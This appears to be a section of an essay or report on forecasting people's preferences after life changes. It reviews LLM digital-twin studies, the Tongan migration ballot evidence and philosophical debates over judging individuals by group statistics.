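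### Language models as stand-ins for one person

Several groups have asked language models to answer questions as a particular person would, often calling the result a digital twin. The best-known example is the study by Park and colleagues, described earlier. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the study's interview-based models scored 83 per cent and models given only basic demographic facts scored 74 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean matching people's answers as consistently as they repeated them themselves. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, the two-hour interview improved raw accuracy by about seven percentage points over demographic facts alone.

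*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found almost no gain in accuracy from giving digital twins a person's full survey record instead of only demographic facts. Twins with the full record scored 0.748 and twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how well language models predict the difference between a person's answer and the average answer. They subtracted the average answer to each question, so that a model gained no accuracy by giving everyone the typical answer. In four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the variation in these differences. In all four, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the language model.

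Inconsistent answers don't fully explain why the models failed. Ahn and colleagues used a survey of about 2,000 Americans who had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, and found that about 61 per cent of the variation in answers was stable. The language model captured less than a tenth of that stable variation. Most of it was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the question-specific part, while the model recovered about 10 per cent.

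Given the same personal records, an ordinary regression did better than the language model, accounting for 15.4 per cent of the variation in that survey compared with 5.3 per cent. Ahn and colleagues point out that the regression had an advantage because it was also fitted to other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Imputation uses the same kind of information, so for the woman of 31, a modest statistical model fitted to mothers' answers might be more informative than a chatbot given her diary. Training the language models on people's answers did not help, and they recovered less of the question-specific variation afterwards. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so later ones may be better.

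Personality tests have produced a similar result. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models samples of people's writing and had them fill in personality questionnaires as those people. Many of the models stayed close to typical scores, so their average error was low, but they predicted unusually high or low scores poorly. GPT-4 was a partial exception.

Personal data may also be too sparse to use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of chatbot responses. Knowing about the individual improved predictions of which response a person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Participants had stable tastes, but about six conversations each were too few to estimate those tastes well. Direct requests for shorter answers predicted how much participants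 rewarded short answers, but the importance they gave to broad qualities did not. A forecast for a woman would therefore probably be more useful if she described specific choices she has made, such as turning down a job because of the travel.

In all these tests, the model had to imitate people who were not known to have been through an upheaval. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a change in preferences, using invented users with six months of generated conversations. For example, a user who liked discussing philosophical questions at length might become a chief executive. She mentions the new job but never says that she now wants short, direct advice. The model has to choose between five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

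The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and all 25 picked the outdated reply more often than random errors would explain. Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations, which partly explains the low scores. Their test of two newer models on 200 questions is more informative. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had apparently failed to infer from the event how the user's preferences would change.

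Human readers could often make that inference. For 52 of 60 questions, at least two of three readers chose the intended answer after seeing a short extract, the old preference and five possible new ones. Their task was easier than the models' task. In both tasks, a language model had invented the changes in preference, and real people may not change in the way that seems most natural in a story.

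### People's forecasts of their own preferences

To make the invented changes more realistic, Li and colleagues first followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, including attitudes to risk, planning and work, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated those six again in the next survey.

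Li and colleagues count an event as having changed someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events they analysed, 17.5 per cent met this definition, and the ratings that moved did so by 3.6 points on average. The figure is 46 per cent with a threshold of two points and 70 per cent with a threshold of one. Some of this movement must be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely give identical ratings two weeks apart. Comparing participants whose event went ahead with those who reported that theirs had fallen through would better show how much the events themselves mattered, but Li and colleagues left cancelled events out of their main estimate.

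The participants also predicted their own future ratings, up to twelve weeks ahead. Li and colleagues released these forecasts with the rest of the data, but do not report how accurate they were. They suggest using the forecasts to test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If people have this bias, their forecasts should change less over time than the ratings they later gave.

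Researchers could use the same data to compare the errors of self-forecasts and imputation for every participant. Suppose a participant rates long working hours at 6 before starting a new job and predicts that she will still rate them at 6. If other people who started new jobs lowered their ratings by an average of 2 points, imputation would predict a 4. Researchers should also test a rule that repeats the current rating, because it could be hard to improve on over two weeks. The results would apply mainly to small changes in an unusual group, since 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

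Research on predicting people's behavior gives some reason to expect imputation to work well. According to a review in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), people underestimate how long their own tasks will take and overestimate how generous they will be. They rely on their plans and current intentions, and give too little weight to how similar plans turned out. Observers are often more accurate because they pay more attention to past performance. But observers can also be too hopeful, and the paper's own finding is that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

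The woman of 31 also has no past performance as a mother, so an observer would have to use other mothers' experience. The speed-dating and personality experiments described earlier support using others' experience to predict how someone will feel, but they did not test predictions of what someone will come to care about.

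## Migration as a worked case

A 33-year-old schoolteacher in the Pacific kingdom of Tonga is thinking of moving to New Zealand with his wife and children. He asks an adviser, who might be a cousin or an AI system, how the move would affect him. The evidence is better for him than for the 31-year-old woman, because New Zealand chooses some of its Tongan migrants by random ballot, and economists have followed the winners and losers for about ten years.

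### Comparing migrants with their new neighbours

In some studies, migrants are less satisfied with life than the people around them. The sociologist Nirna Safi, for example, compared immigrants with native-born people in 13 European countries and concluded that being a first-generation migrant reduces life satisfaction in most of those countries. Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012) object in *Miserable Migrants?* that this gap is irrelevant to her conclusion, because it does not show how satisfied the immigrants would have been at home.

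Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher would rate his life at 5 if he stayed in Tonga, and that New Zealanders average 7.5. If he moves and rises to 6.5, he will be a point less satisfied than the average New Zealander but 1.5 points more satisfied than if he had stayed. According to the 2018 World Happiness Report, migrants' happiness depends largely on how happy people are in the destination, but also slightly on how happy people are in the country they left. Migrants are therefore less happy than locals in the happiest countries and happier than locals in the least happy ones. Comparing them with locals would make migration look harmful in the happiest countries and beneficial in the least happy ones, whatever its effect on the migrants.

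Self-selection is again a problem when comparing migrants with people who stayed at home. John Knight and Ramani Gunatilaka found that rural Chinese who had moved to cities were less happy than people still in the countryside, although their incomes were about 2.4 times as high. City life may have disappointed them, or unhappy villagers may have been the most likely to leave.

### New Zealand's ballot

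In 2002 New Zealand created the Pacific Access Category, which lets 250 Tongans a year settle permanently. Applicants must be between 18 and 45 and meet requirements on English, health and character. A random ballot then picks the winners, and in 2002–05 about one applicant in ten won. Winners have six months to get a full-time job offer in New Zealand. They can bring a spouse and unmarried children up to age 24, but not parents or siblings.

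In 2005 Stillman's team surveyed 101 households of winners who had moved, on average 11 months earlier, and 124 households of unsuccessful applicants in Tonga. They also surveyed 29 households of winners still in Tonga. About three years later they reinterviewed 89, 75 and 21 of these households, respectively. Because some winners had not moved, the team used the complier formula from the section on lotteries. None of the unsuccessful applicants had found another way into New Zealand, so the compliers were the winners who moved.

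The winners in the sample were more likely than the losers to have had a job beforehand (81 per cent compared with 57), but adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the results. By the second round, the researchers had lost about 40 per cent of the unsuccessful households, compared with 12 per cent of the migrants. They attribute this to limited fieldwork in Tonga, and the results were similar among people they interviewed in both rounds.

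Within a year, moving raised earnings by 263 per cent, adding about NZ$308 a week to the NZ$117 that unsuccessful applicants earned. Three years later, the gain was NZ$367 a week, while unsuccessful applicants earned NZ$105. By then, unsuccessful applicants' households spent 81 per cent of their budgets on food, and migrating had reduced that share by 48 percentage points.

The effects on how people felt were less uniform. The table gives the estimated effect of moving, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

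| | Unsuccessful applicants, second round | Effect after about one year | Effect after about four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1–5) | 4.3 | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.1) | −0.8 (−1.0 to −0.5) |
| Other mental health (4–20) | 12.5 | +1.8 (1.2 to 2.3) | +3.0 (2.0 to 3.9) |
| Welfare ladder (1–10) | 6.1 | not asked | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.5) |
| Respect ladder (1–10) | 6.8 | not asked | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
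| Income meets needs (1–4) | 2.2 | not asked | +0.25 (0.03 to 0.46) |

Interviewers asked how much of the past month the person had been happy. The other mental health questions covered feeling calm, cheerful, downhearted and nervous. For the ladders, people said which of ten imagined steps they were on. One ladder ran from the poorest people at the bottom to the rich at the top, and the other from people whom nobody respects to very respected people. The published version, *Miserable Migrants?* (2015), reports the same mixed pattern.

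It is strange that people are happy less often but calmer or less downhearted, and the study doesn't explain why. An adviser would discourage the teacher by quoting only the first row and encourage him by quoting only the second.

The second row also shows why migrants' own histories can mislead. Unsuccessful applicants' average mental health score fell from 15.0 to 12.5 between the two rounds, while Tonga went through a recession. Adding the estimated effects to these scores gives migrants averages of roughly 16.8 and 15.5, so their mental health had probably worsened too, but by less. A migrant who compared himself only with his own first year might blame New Zealand for the decline, even though it would have been steeper if he had stayed in Tonga.

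### What the migrants remembered

Interviewers also asked 98 migrants where they had stood on each ladder when they last lived in Tonga. Men said they were now about three-quarters of a step higher on the welfare ladder than they had been in Tonga, and two-thirds of a step higher on the respect ladder. Women reported a similar rise in welfare but no clear change in respect. But the migrants placed themselves no higher than the unsuccessful applicants did on the welfare ladder, and 0.8 of a step lower on the respect ladder.

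Both comparisons could be right if the people who stayed had moved up the ladders since the migrants left. That seems unlikely for welfare, because their wages had fallen slightly. Stillman and colleagues suggest instead that the migrants had re-evaluated their old lives by the standards of their new surroundings.

A ladder that runs from the poorest people to the rich doesn't specify which people. Many of the migrants had been teachers, nurses or public servants in Tonga, where their pay put them at the 73rd percentile of earnings. In New Zealand they began as farmhands, janitors and labourers, in jobs that paid about three-quarters of the median wage. Suppose a teacher in Tonga compares himself with other Tongans and places himself on step 6. Four years later he also compares himself with Auckland's lawyers and landlords, and says 6 again. By this new standard he rates his old life a 5,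 so he reports having climbed a step. An unsuccessful applicant who still compares himself with other Tongans also says 6. The teacher has therefore gained one step by his own recollection but none when compared with the control group, although his wages are more than four times what they would have been.

This resembles the response shift described earlier, and it has some independent support. Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2015), in *The Long-Term Impacts of International Migration*, point out that Tongans who go to New Zealand only for seasonal farm work do rise on the ladder, compared with people in households without seasonal workers. The seasonal workers intend to go home, so they presumably still measure themselves against other Tongans. But they were not chosen by ballot, and they more often lacked formal jobs, so the money may have made more difference to them.

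Interviewers asked the ladder questions only in the second round, so nobody knows where the migrants would have placed themselves before they left. Faulty memory could also explain the difference, as with the transplant patients. A changed comparison group explains the ladder answers better than the fall in happiness, since a question about how often someone felt happy does not mention other people. A man could be unhappy because he went from teacher to janitor or because he missed his parents, and the survey cannot show which mattered more.

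An AI system trained on migrants' own accounts would learn the version they remember. It would tell the teacher that men like him gained respect by moving. That is probably a correct forecast of what he would say in four years (his Y1, looking back), but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of the difference the move would make (Y1 minus Y0). To correct the estimate, the system would need accounts from people who applied and lost, and they have little reason to write about a migration that never happened.

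Stillman and colleagues found that regressions on ordinary survey data from either country would also have failed to predict the effects of migration. Among people in Tonga, each extra NZ$100 a week was associated with being about half a step higher on both ladders, holding employment and rank in the wage distribution constant. A crude extrapolation to the migrants' extra NZ$367 predicts a rise of about 1.8 steps in welfare and 1.7 in respect, whereas the ballot estimates were +0.1 and −0.8. Among the migrants in New Zealand, earnings had no detectable relation to either ladder or to happiness.

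### Ten years later

Between late 2013 and early 2015 the same economists traced 194 of the 307 winners who had ever moved, along with 182 unsuccessful applicants. The gain in earnings was still NZ$340 a week, or 271 per cent. It had not grown, although many migrants had studied or changed jobs, and on average they never regained the occupational status they had before moving. Gibson and colleagues put the lifetime gain at NZ$315,000 in present value. The households of the migrants' parents or elder siblings received only about NZ$215 a year in extra remittances, and their income and spending did not measurably rise. This finding is relevant to the teacher if he hopes to transform his parents' lives by moving.

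The migrants still had better overall mental health, but the gain was 0.9 points on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with 1.9 after one year. Neither the welfare ladder nor the respect ladder showed an effect. Gibson and colleagues call this consistent with the earlier results, which is true of welfare but not of respect. The new estimate for respect is −0.05, with a range from −0.4 to 0.3, so the earlier loss had probably shrunk or disappeared. They do not report happiness separately, so it is unclear whether the fall in happiness lasted.

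The follow-up also came closer than most research to asking about values. In *The Long-Term Impact of International Migration on Economic Decision-Making*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) measured patience, attitudes to risk and beliefs about markets. They asked, for example, whether people would give up a safe job for one with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a fifth, and whether they would rather have NZ$1,000 now or NZ$1,500 in a year. Some participants also chose between gambles for real money. After about nine years in a richer and more individualistic country, the migrants' answers did not differ detectably from those of people who had lost the ballot.

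This leaves room for moderate changes. Among unsuccessful applicants, 52 per cent would take the risky job, and moving could have lowered or raised that share by up to 19 percentage points. (The paper's range of 14 points either way is for the effect of winning the ballot, and not every winner moved.) Twenty-eight per cent thought money indispensable to happiness, and moving could have lowered that share by up to 11 points or raised it by up to 26. A joint test of 20 outcomes found no sign of any effect, which makes a broad shift in outlook unlikely but doesn't show whether any single belief changed.

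When the teacher wonders whether he would change, he is probably thinking of church, rank or duty to his family rather than risk and patience. The study did not measure how much people cared about those things. The nearest evidence concerns contact with one parent or sibling in Tonga. Among unsuccessful applicants, 77 per cent were in touch with this relative every week, and moving lowered the share by 35 percentage points. Moving also made people much less likely to consult the relative about money, but more likely to trust the relative to return something they had lent. In a game where the pair could multiply a sum of money by trusting each other, migrants and their relatives did no worse than pairs who had both stayed in Tonga. None of these results shows that the migrants cared less about their families.

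Gibson and colleagues suggest that other voluntary changes, including having children, may also leave such preferences unchanged. This is a guess, and even if it were right, it would not reassure the woman of 31 much, because she could become a mother, remain as cautious and patient as before, and still stop wanting to be a partner in her firm.

### Who goes back

Hardly any of these migrants went home. One person in the first survey had returned after four years, and the later study found no return migration, although 11 of the 194 winners it traced had moved on to Australia or Britain. Return migration therefore probably caused little survivorship bias. However, the later study did not reach 113 of the 307 winners who had moved, and people who had left New Zealand may have been harder to find.

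A low rate of return migration is weak evidence that migrants endorse their decision. A man who misses Tonga may stay for his children's schooling or because he would earn less than a quarter as much at home.

Temporary migration is common elsewhere, and migrants may plan to return. IZA World of Labor's *Migrant well-being after leaving transition economies* reports that temporary migrants from countries on the European Union's eastern border can earn more after going home if they invested in their skills before leaving. An adviser who heard only from migrants still abroad would miss those who had returned.

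### Other lotteries and other journeys

Studies of other visa lotteries confirm that migrants make large income gains, but they add little about feelings or values. The economist Michael Clemens studied Indian software workers whose American visas depended on a lottery. Those who moved earned about six times as much as those who stayed, though both groups worked for the same company and used the same technology. Researchers have used lotteries in Samoa and Ethiopia mainly to study the families left behind. VoxDev's *Migration Helps Migrants* treats such lotteries as compelling evidence on income, and finds that the gains are large compared with those from most programmes that try to raise incomes within poor countries.

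For well-being across many countries, the adviser has to rely on studies that match migrants with similar people who have not moved. The largest covers 36,000 first-generation migrants from more than 150 countries. Gallup, which supplied the data, reports that migrants rate their lives 9 per cent higher on average as a result of moving, and that those who went from sub-Saharan Africa to Western Europe gained 29 per cent. People who left Western Europe for Central or Eastern Europe generally did not gain. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *migrants worldwide 9 percent happier after moving abroad* reports that people who moved between the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not generally gain either. The teacher's journey, from a poorer country to a richer one, looks more like those with large gains. Still, matching cannot remove unrecorded differences between migrants and those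 who stayed, and life ratings, like the Tongan ladders, depend on whom people compare themselves with.

Studies that track changes over time also find that well-being rises after emigration. *In Transit* (2014) combined matching with changes over time and found that leaving formerly communist countries raised income, subjective well-being and satisfaction with freedom. German researchers followed people through the move. According to *New publication about the well-being of international migrants* (2024), a summary by one of them, well-being rose with emigration and stayed higher for the first years. How much it rose depended on how people had negotiated the decision to move. If the teacher's wife would be moving reluctantly, the average for willing couples is a poor guide for either spouse.

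The reason for moving matters too. *How Does The Motive of Migration Impact Migrants?* (Alabshar, Giyarsih and Pitoyo, 2025) used Indonesian surveys from 2007 and 2014 and found that people who moved to cope with a risk became somewhat less optimistic about their future. The Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* describes how many refugees who reach safety in southern Europe then travel north in search of a better life, because survival is no longer their main worry. This change in priorities need not be a change in values, since they may always have wanted a good job but had more urgent needs.

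Migrants' circumstances after arrival also differ. *Are migrants more satisfied with their lives than stayers?* (2025) found that poverty and assets mattered to how migrants and their descendants judged their lives, and that living in a more generous welfare state did not necessarily make them more satisfied.

### What the adviser could tell him

The teacher closely resembles the typical applicant, who was 33 and married, with 11 or 12 years of schooling. The ballot results therefore apply to people like him, provided he can get a job offer and Tongans still fare much as they did then in New Zealand's labour market.

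The adviser can be confident about income. The teacher would probably earn three to four times as much within a year and keep earning that much, though in a job with less status than teaching.

The adviser should tell him about the different effects on feelings separately, without combining them into one answer. Four years after moving, people like him were happy less often than if they had stayed and rated their social standing lower, but they did better on the other measures of mental health. After ten years, some of the mental health benefit remained and the loss of standing had probably faded. He should also expect to say, looking back, that his social standing rose, and he should not take other migrants' saying so as proof that theirs did. These are averages, and the ballot cannot be used to tell how many people's moods changed in the opposite direction.

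The ballot studies provide much less evidence about values. They detected no change in migrants' patience or in their attitudes to risk and money, but moderate changes are possible, and the studies did not cover much of what he cares about. He could ask several Tongans in Auckland how they spent last Sunday and when they last turned down work for a family funeral. He should then ask people in Tonga who entered the ballot and lost the same questions.

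## Whether it is wrong to predict a person's values from a group

Suppose the Tongan teacher replies to the adviser's forecast, "But I'm not other Tongans." He might mean the forecast is probably wrong about him. He might accept that it is probably right, but think figures about other people are the wrong kind of evidence for a judgement about him. Or he might think the adviser wrongs him by judging him this way, however good the evidence is.

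Better data could in principle answer the complaint about accuracy, which the earlier sections covered. The complaints about the kind of evidence and about being wronged could remain even with perfect data. Philosophers and lawyers have discussed these two complaints mostly in connection with courts, employers and hospitals.

### Bare statistical evidence

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than false. Cohen thinks it would still be plainly unjust for the spectator to lose. If the organisers can win against him, they can win against everyone else, and collect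 1,000 admission fees although 499 people have already paid.

When the only support for a claim about one person is a frequency in a group, philosophers call it bare, or naked, statistical evidence. The problem arises even when the probability is high. Ross (2020), in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, describes a riot in which people carry 100 televisions out of a shop and only one has been paid for. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of them. The chance that he stole it is 99 per cent, yet on a common view a court should not convict him on that figure alone, even though courts regularly convict people on other evidence that is less reliable.

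One explanation is that the evidence against Joel would have been the same if he had paid. A witness, by contrast, would probably not have reported seeing him climb out through the window if he had paid. Philosophers call evidence sensitive if it would have been different had the claim been false. But courts do not always require sensitive evidence. Ross notes that British courts have held employers liable for asbestos-related diseases on statistical evidence of risk, because victims often cannot show which exposure made them ill.

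*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) raises a different doubt about the rodeo example, pointing out that real courts do not start with a defendant and then try to find out whether he did some loosely specified thing. But an adviser does start with a person, so the example may fit advice better than it fits law.

### Sharadin's argument about patients

*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin 2018) applies the puzzle to tools that predict what an unconscious patient would want. In its legal example, a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. The Blue Bus Company is still much more likely to be responsible, but most American courts would not find against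 it.

1. It is wrong to find against the Blue Bus Company on ownership figures alone, however high the percentage.
2. A patient preference predictor also relies on figures about a group.
3. The doctors' decision, like the court's, matters morally.
4. No other difference between the two cases justifies treating them differently.
5. So it is wrong to choose a patient's treatment on a predictor's output alone.

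Sharadin does not commit himself to the first step. He concludes only that anyone who accepts it should have the same worry about predictors.

Sharadin supports the comparison with an example in which predictors are used in a way nobody recommends. In it, you have written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care, but the hospital provides it anyway because 99.94 per cent of people with your characteristics want it. You cannot complain that this makes you less likely to get what you want, because people are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, and we can set the percentage high enough to outweigh your directive. Sharadin also stipulates that you did not care about the directive for its own sake. If you still have a complaint, it seems to be about the kind of evidence the hospital used.

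But much of the resentment in this example probably comes from the hospital overruling what you wrote. If a patient has left no directive and has no relatives, it is hard to see what her doctors should use instead of the figures. The fourth step is also doubtful because the company pays nothing by default when a court lacks enough evidence, whereas doctors may have no default when they don't know whether a patient would want a ventilator. They need a reason either to use one or not to.

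Sharadin doubts that predictors violate autonomy by treating a patient's preferences as if her age or sex had caused them. He gives the example of a guest who brings wine instead of ale because his host listens to National Public Radio (NPR), whose listeners tend to prefer wine. The guest need not think that the radio made her like wine or that she had no choice. She might be offended if he said only, "I know you listen to NPR," but she has little reason to be once he explains that he was trying to bring something she would like. The example supports prediction itself, but an unconscious patient, unlike the host, cannot correct a wrong prediction.

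### A friend's advice and a survey's

Some theorists doubt that individual evidence differs in kind from statistical evidence. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie". This suggests that the two are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are, even though it seems to be evidence about those two people in particular. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar whom they quote, calls such apparently individual analysis "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Ross notes that we could also judge an eyewitness by how often comparable witnesses are mistaken.

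Suppose the 31-year-old woman learns from a survey that 70 per cent of mothers like her come to care less about their careers, but an old friend tells her that she won't. If the friend says this because none of her other friends changed when they became mothers, she is also predicting from a group, and a very small one. If the friend says it because the woman kept working throughout her father's illness, the evidence is more personal, but the friend is still assuming that people who hold on to their work through one upheaval tend to do so through another.

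The friend's second reason is more sensitive to the woman's own history than the survey figure is. If the woman had given up work when her father fell ill, the friend would probably have said something else. The difference is one of degree, because a survey could ask mothers how they had behaved in earlier crises, and some friends tell everybody the same thing.

Personal evidence also does not always outweigh the group figure. Suppose the friend judges correctly for 68 per cent of the women who would change and 68 per cent of those who would not, which was the overall accuracy of the surrogates described earlier. Among 100 such women, she would say "Not you" to about 20 of the 30 who would not change and 22 of the 70 who would. A woman who hears "Not you" should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that she would change from 70 to about 52 per cent. If she ignored the survey because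 it was about other people, she would expect not to change, even though the combined evidence still slightly favours change.

### Treating someone as an individual

Even if the evidence is sound, the adviser may wrong the person by using it. People often express this objection as a right to be treated as an individual and not merely as a member of a group. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examined this right in *We Are All Different* (2011). On one interpretation, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. An employer could then consider an applicant's sex if nothing else were known about her, but would have to read her CV if it were available.

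The main objection is that this requirement does not rule out judging people by their groups. If adding a woman's sex to 200 other facts about her improves a prediction, the requirement is a reason to add it. The requirement also rests on accuracy, because the reason to use more information is that it usually makes the prediction more accurate. The complaint would therefore no longer apply to a perfectly accurate prediction. Lippert-Rasmussen himself doubts that statistical discrimination is wrong in itself.

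Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) leaves more room for that complaint. He argues that people partly shape who they are through their choices. Treating someone as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, and not judging what she will do as if she were unable to decide for herself. An employer who infers that a woman lacks ambition because she turned down two promotions is responding to her choices, unlike one who infers it from her sex.

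Under Eidelson's account, an adviser can give a person's past choices less weight when they are less relevant, and a transformative experience may make them much less relevant to what the person will value. The adviser still could not ignore what the woman has done with her life so far, but might be allowed to base a forecast mainly on other mothers. The account therefore protects her least when advisers have most reason to rely on other people's reports.

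### Moral stakes and belief

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong someone. In their example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for months comes home from a reception where someone spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells the wine and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but he may reasonably feel that she has wronged him.

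Basu holds that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when it could wrong someone in this way. In a related argument, Renée Bolinger says that people should not accept a racial generalisation about an individual, meaning treat it as settled when deciding what to do, if their evidence is too weak given the harm a mistake could do. On this view, the woman who handed John Hope Franklin her coat check at the Cosmos Club did not have enough evidence to risk insulting him.

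Critics object that the moral harm of a belief is not evidence against it. Defenders can reply that the stakes affect how much evidence is enough, not how probable the belief is. A cook who is 99 per cent sure that a dish contains no nuts should still check before serving it to a guest with a nut allergy.

A more serious difficulty for predictions about values is that mistakes in either direction can do harm. An adviser who wrongly tells the woman that motherhood will make her less ambitious may discourage her from seeking a partnership in her firm. One who wrongly tells her that it won't may encourage her to take on commitments she will later resent. If the stakes raise the standard of evidence for both beliefs, the adviser should hold neither and instead tell her how likely the change is, which is still a prediction.

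### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, discuss people whom an algorithm misjudges through no fault of their own. Every rule learned from data fits some people badly. Usually nobody can identify these people in advance, because developers who knew who they were could correct the rule. Human employers also misjudge applicants, but a candidate whom one employer overlooks may appeal to another. If many employers use the same program, they may all reject her.

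Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits the person in question. How carefully the decision-maker must check depends on three things:

- harm, meaning how badly the decision could affect her
- individualisation, meaning how much relevant information about her the rule uses
- uncertainty, including uncertainty that no further information could remove.

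In one extreme example, a rule decides at birth whether to confine a baby for life on the prediction that he will become a murderer. Even if the rule used everything anyone could know about a newborn, too much about his life would still be open for the prediction to justify the harm.

This is a right to a careful decision, even if the prediction behind it turns out to be mistaken. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the coin gave the right sentence. The distinction matters when nobody can check the prediction. A defendant denied bail cannot prove that he would have returned to court, and a woman who stays childless because of a forecast cannot prove that the forecast was wrong.

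Cen and Raghavan would also require decision-makers to show that a rule is suitable. They criticise the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision about Eric Loomis, whose sentencing involved a risk score calculated by a secret method. The court accepted the score's use of gender because it improved accuracy. Cen and Raghavan reply that accuracy is an average, so it does not establish that the score was suitable for Loomis.

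The strongest objection is that decision-makers who reject a rule must use something else instead. If relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than a patient preference predictor does, doctors who set the predictor aside because she may be an exception expose her to the relatives' mistakes. Cen and Raghavan advise decision-makers to err on the side of less harm when they are too uncertain. This advice is clearer for bail than for a patient whom doctors could harm either by treating or by not treating. And because nobody knows who the exceptions are, everyone must receive the same caution. In practice, the right to be an exception seems to set a standard for when a rule is good enough to use.

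### Three test cases

Suppose that 60 per cent of women in a profession come to say they prefer part-time work, compared with 20 per cent of men. If a career website tells every woman who registers that she will come to prefer part-time work, and lists part-time jobs first, its prediction will be wrong for 40 women in every 100.

Hinsch discusses a similar case in *Fairness and non discrimination*, in which employers hesitate to promote women because they expect women to leave senior positions earlier. An ambitious applicant who has never considered leaving can fairly ask them not to judge her by her group. Hinsch thinks the problem is the information behind the probabilities more than the use of probabilities, since estimates based on too little information are partly unfair as well as unreliable. *Differences that make a difference* gives the same example when discussing profiling, including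 by AI systems that predict professional ambition from gender or age.

The website could easily ask each woman what hours she wants. By not asking, it fails both Lippert-Rasmussen's test and Eidelson's. It also presents a guess as settled when a mistake could do harm, and it may repeat a mistake that others have already made about her. Better data would not remove every objection, because some women who say they prefer part-time work may say so because they cannot find affordable childcare. The website could wrong its users even if they were all women, with no men to compare them with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that disadvantage in discrimination may be measured against how the same person would otherwise have fared.

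A doctor might tell a man who became paralysed last month that most people adapt. She would also be predicting from a group, but if she said nothing, he would probably rely on the common belief that life with paralysis is miserable. The research described earlier suggests that healthy people are often too pessimistic about illness and disability. He also has little experience of paralysis yet, so she would not be ignoring better evidence by telling him about other patients.

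She would wrong him if she presented the figure as a promise. If 80 patients in 100 adapt, "You'll adapt" is false for the other 20, who may blame themselves and not ask for help. She would also wrong him if she used the figure as a reason not to listen to his grief. Under Cen and Raghavan's test, the evidence needed depends on what follows from the prediction. Telling him the figure and arranging to see him again carries little risk, but a hospital that used the same figure to deny him counselling would need much stronger evidence about him in particular.

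When a 31-year-old woman asks an AI system what share of lawyers came to care less about their careers after having children, the objections to predicting from a group are weakest. She has asked about the group, she knows things about herself that the system does not, and she can decide how much the figure matters. Refusing to tell her for fear of stereotyping her would itself show little respect for her judgement.

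The system could still mislead her if it gave a figure for all mothers, or adjusted the figure for her ethnicity, without telling her. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, separates the problem of which facts a predictor may use from that of how much weight to give each one, and adds that there may be several reasonable solutions. An adviser should therefore tell her which mothers the figure describes and which facts about her it takes into account.

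### Consent, personal data and probabilities

Consent matters most when a person can refuse without losing much. The woman who asks for figures can ignore them, but a jobseeker who accepts a website's terms may have no other way to see the jobs. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, says that a patient may have a preference about how others work out what she wants, as well as about the treatment itself. Mainz thinks this counts against using a predictor, though not necessarily enough to rule it out.

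An unconscious patient cannot consent, but she could have consented earlier. Earp and colleagues report Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she still can. Her approval would answer the objection in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that a prediction, even one based on a patient's own data, is not a preference she has considered and authorised. This approach would not help the woman of 31 in the same way, because she cannot confirm her later values now.

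Using a person's own data helps most when she is unusual. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes that prediction is limited for patients whose preferences are atypical for their age or gender, or whose backgrounds are poorly represented in the data. A personalised predictor might detect that such a patient differs from her group. Earp and colleagues also argue that it better meets the standard that predictions should rest on information a person would accept as relevant to her preferences. But a model can use her own data in ways she would reject, as in Marchegiani's example of horror films and life support.

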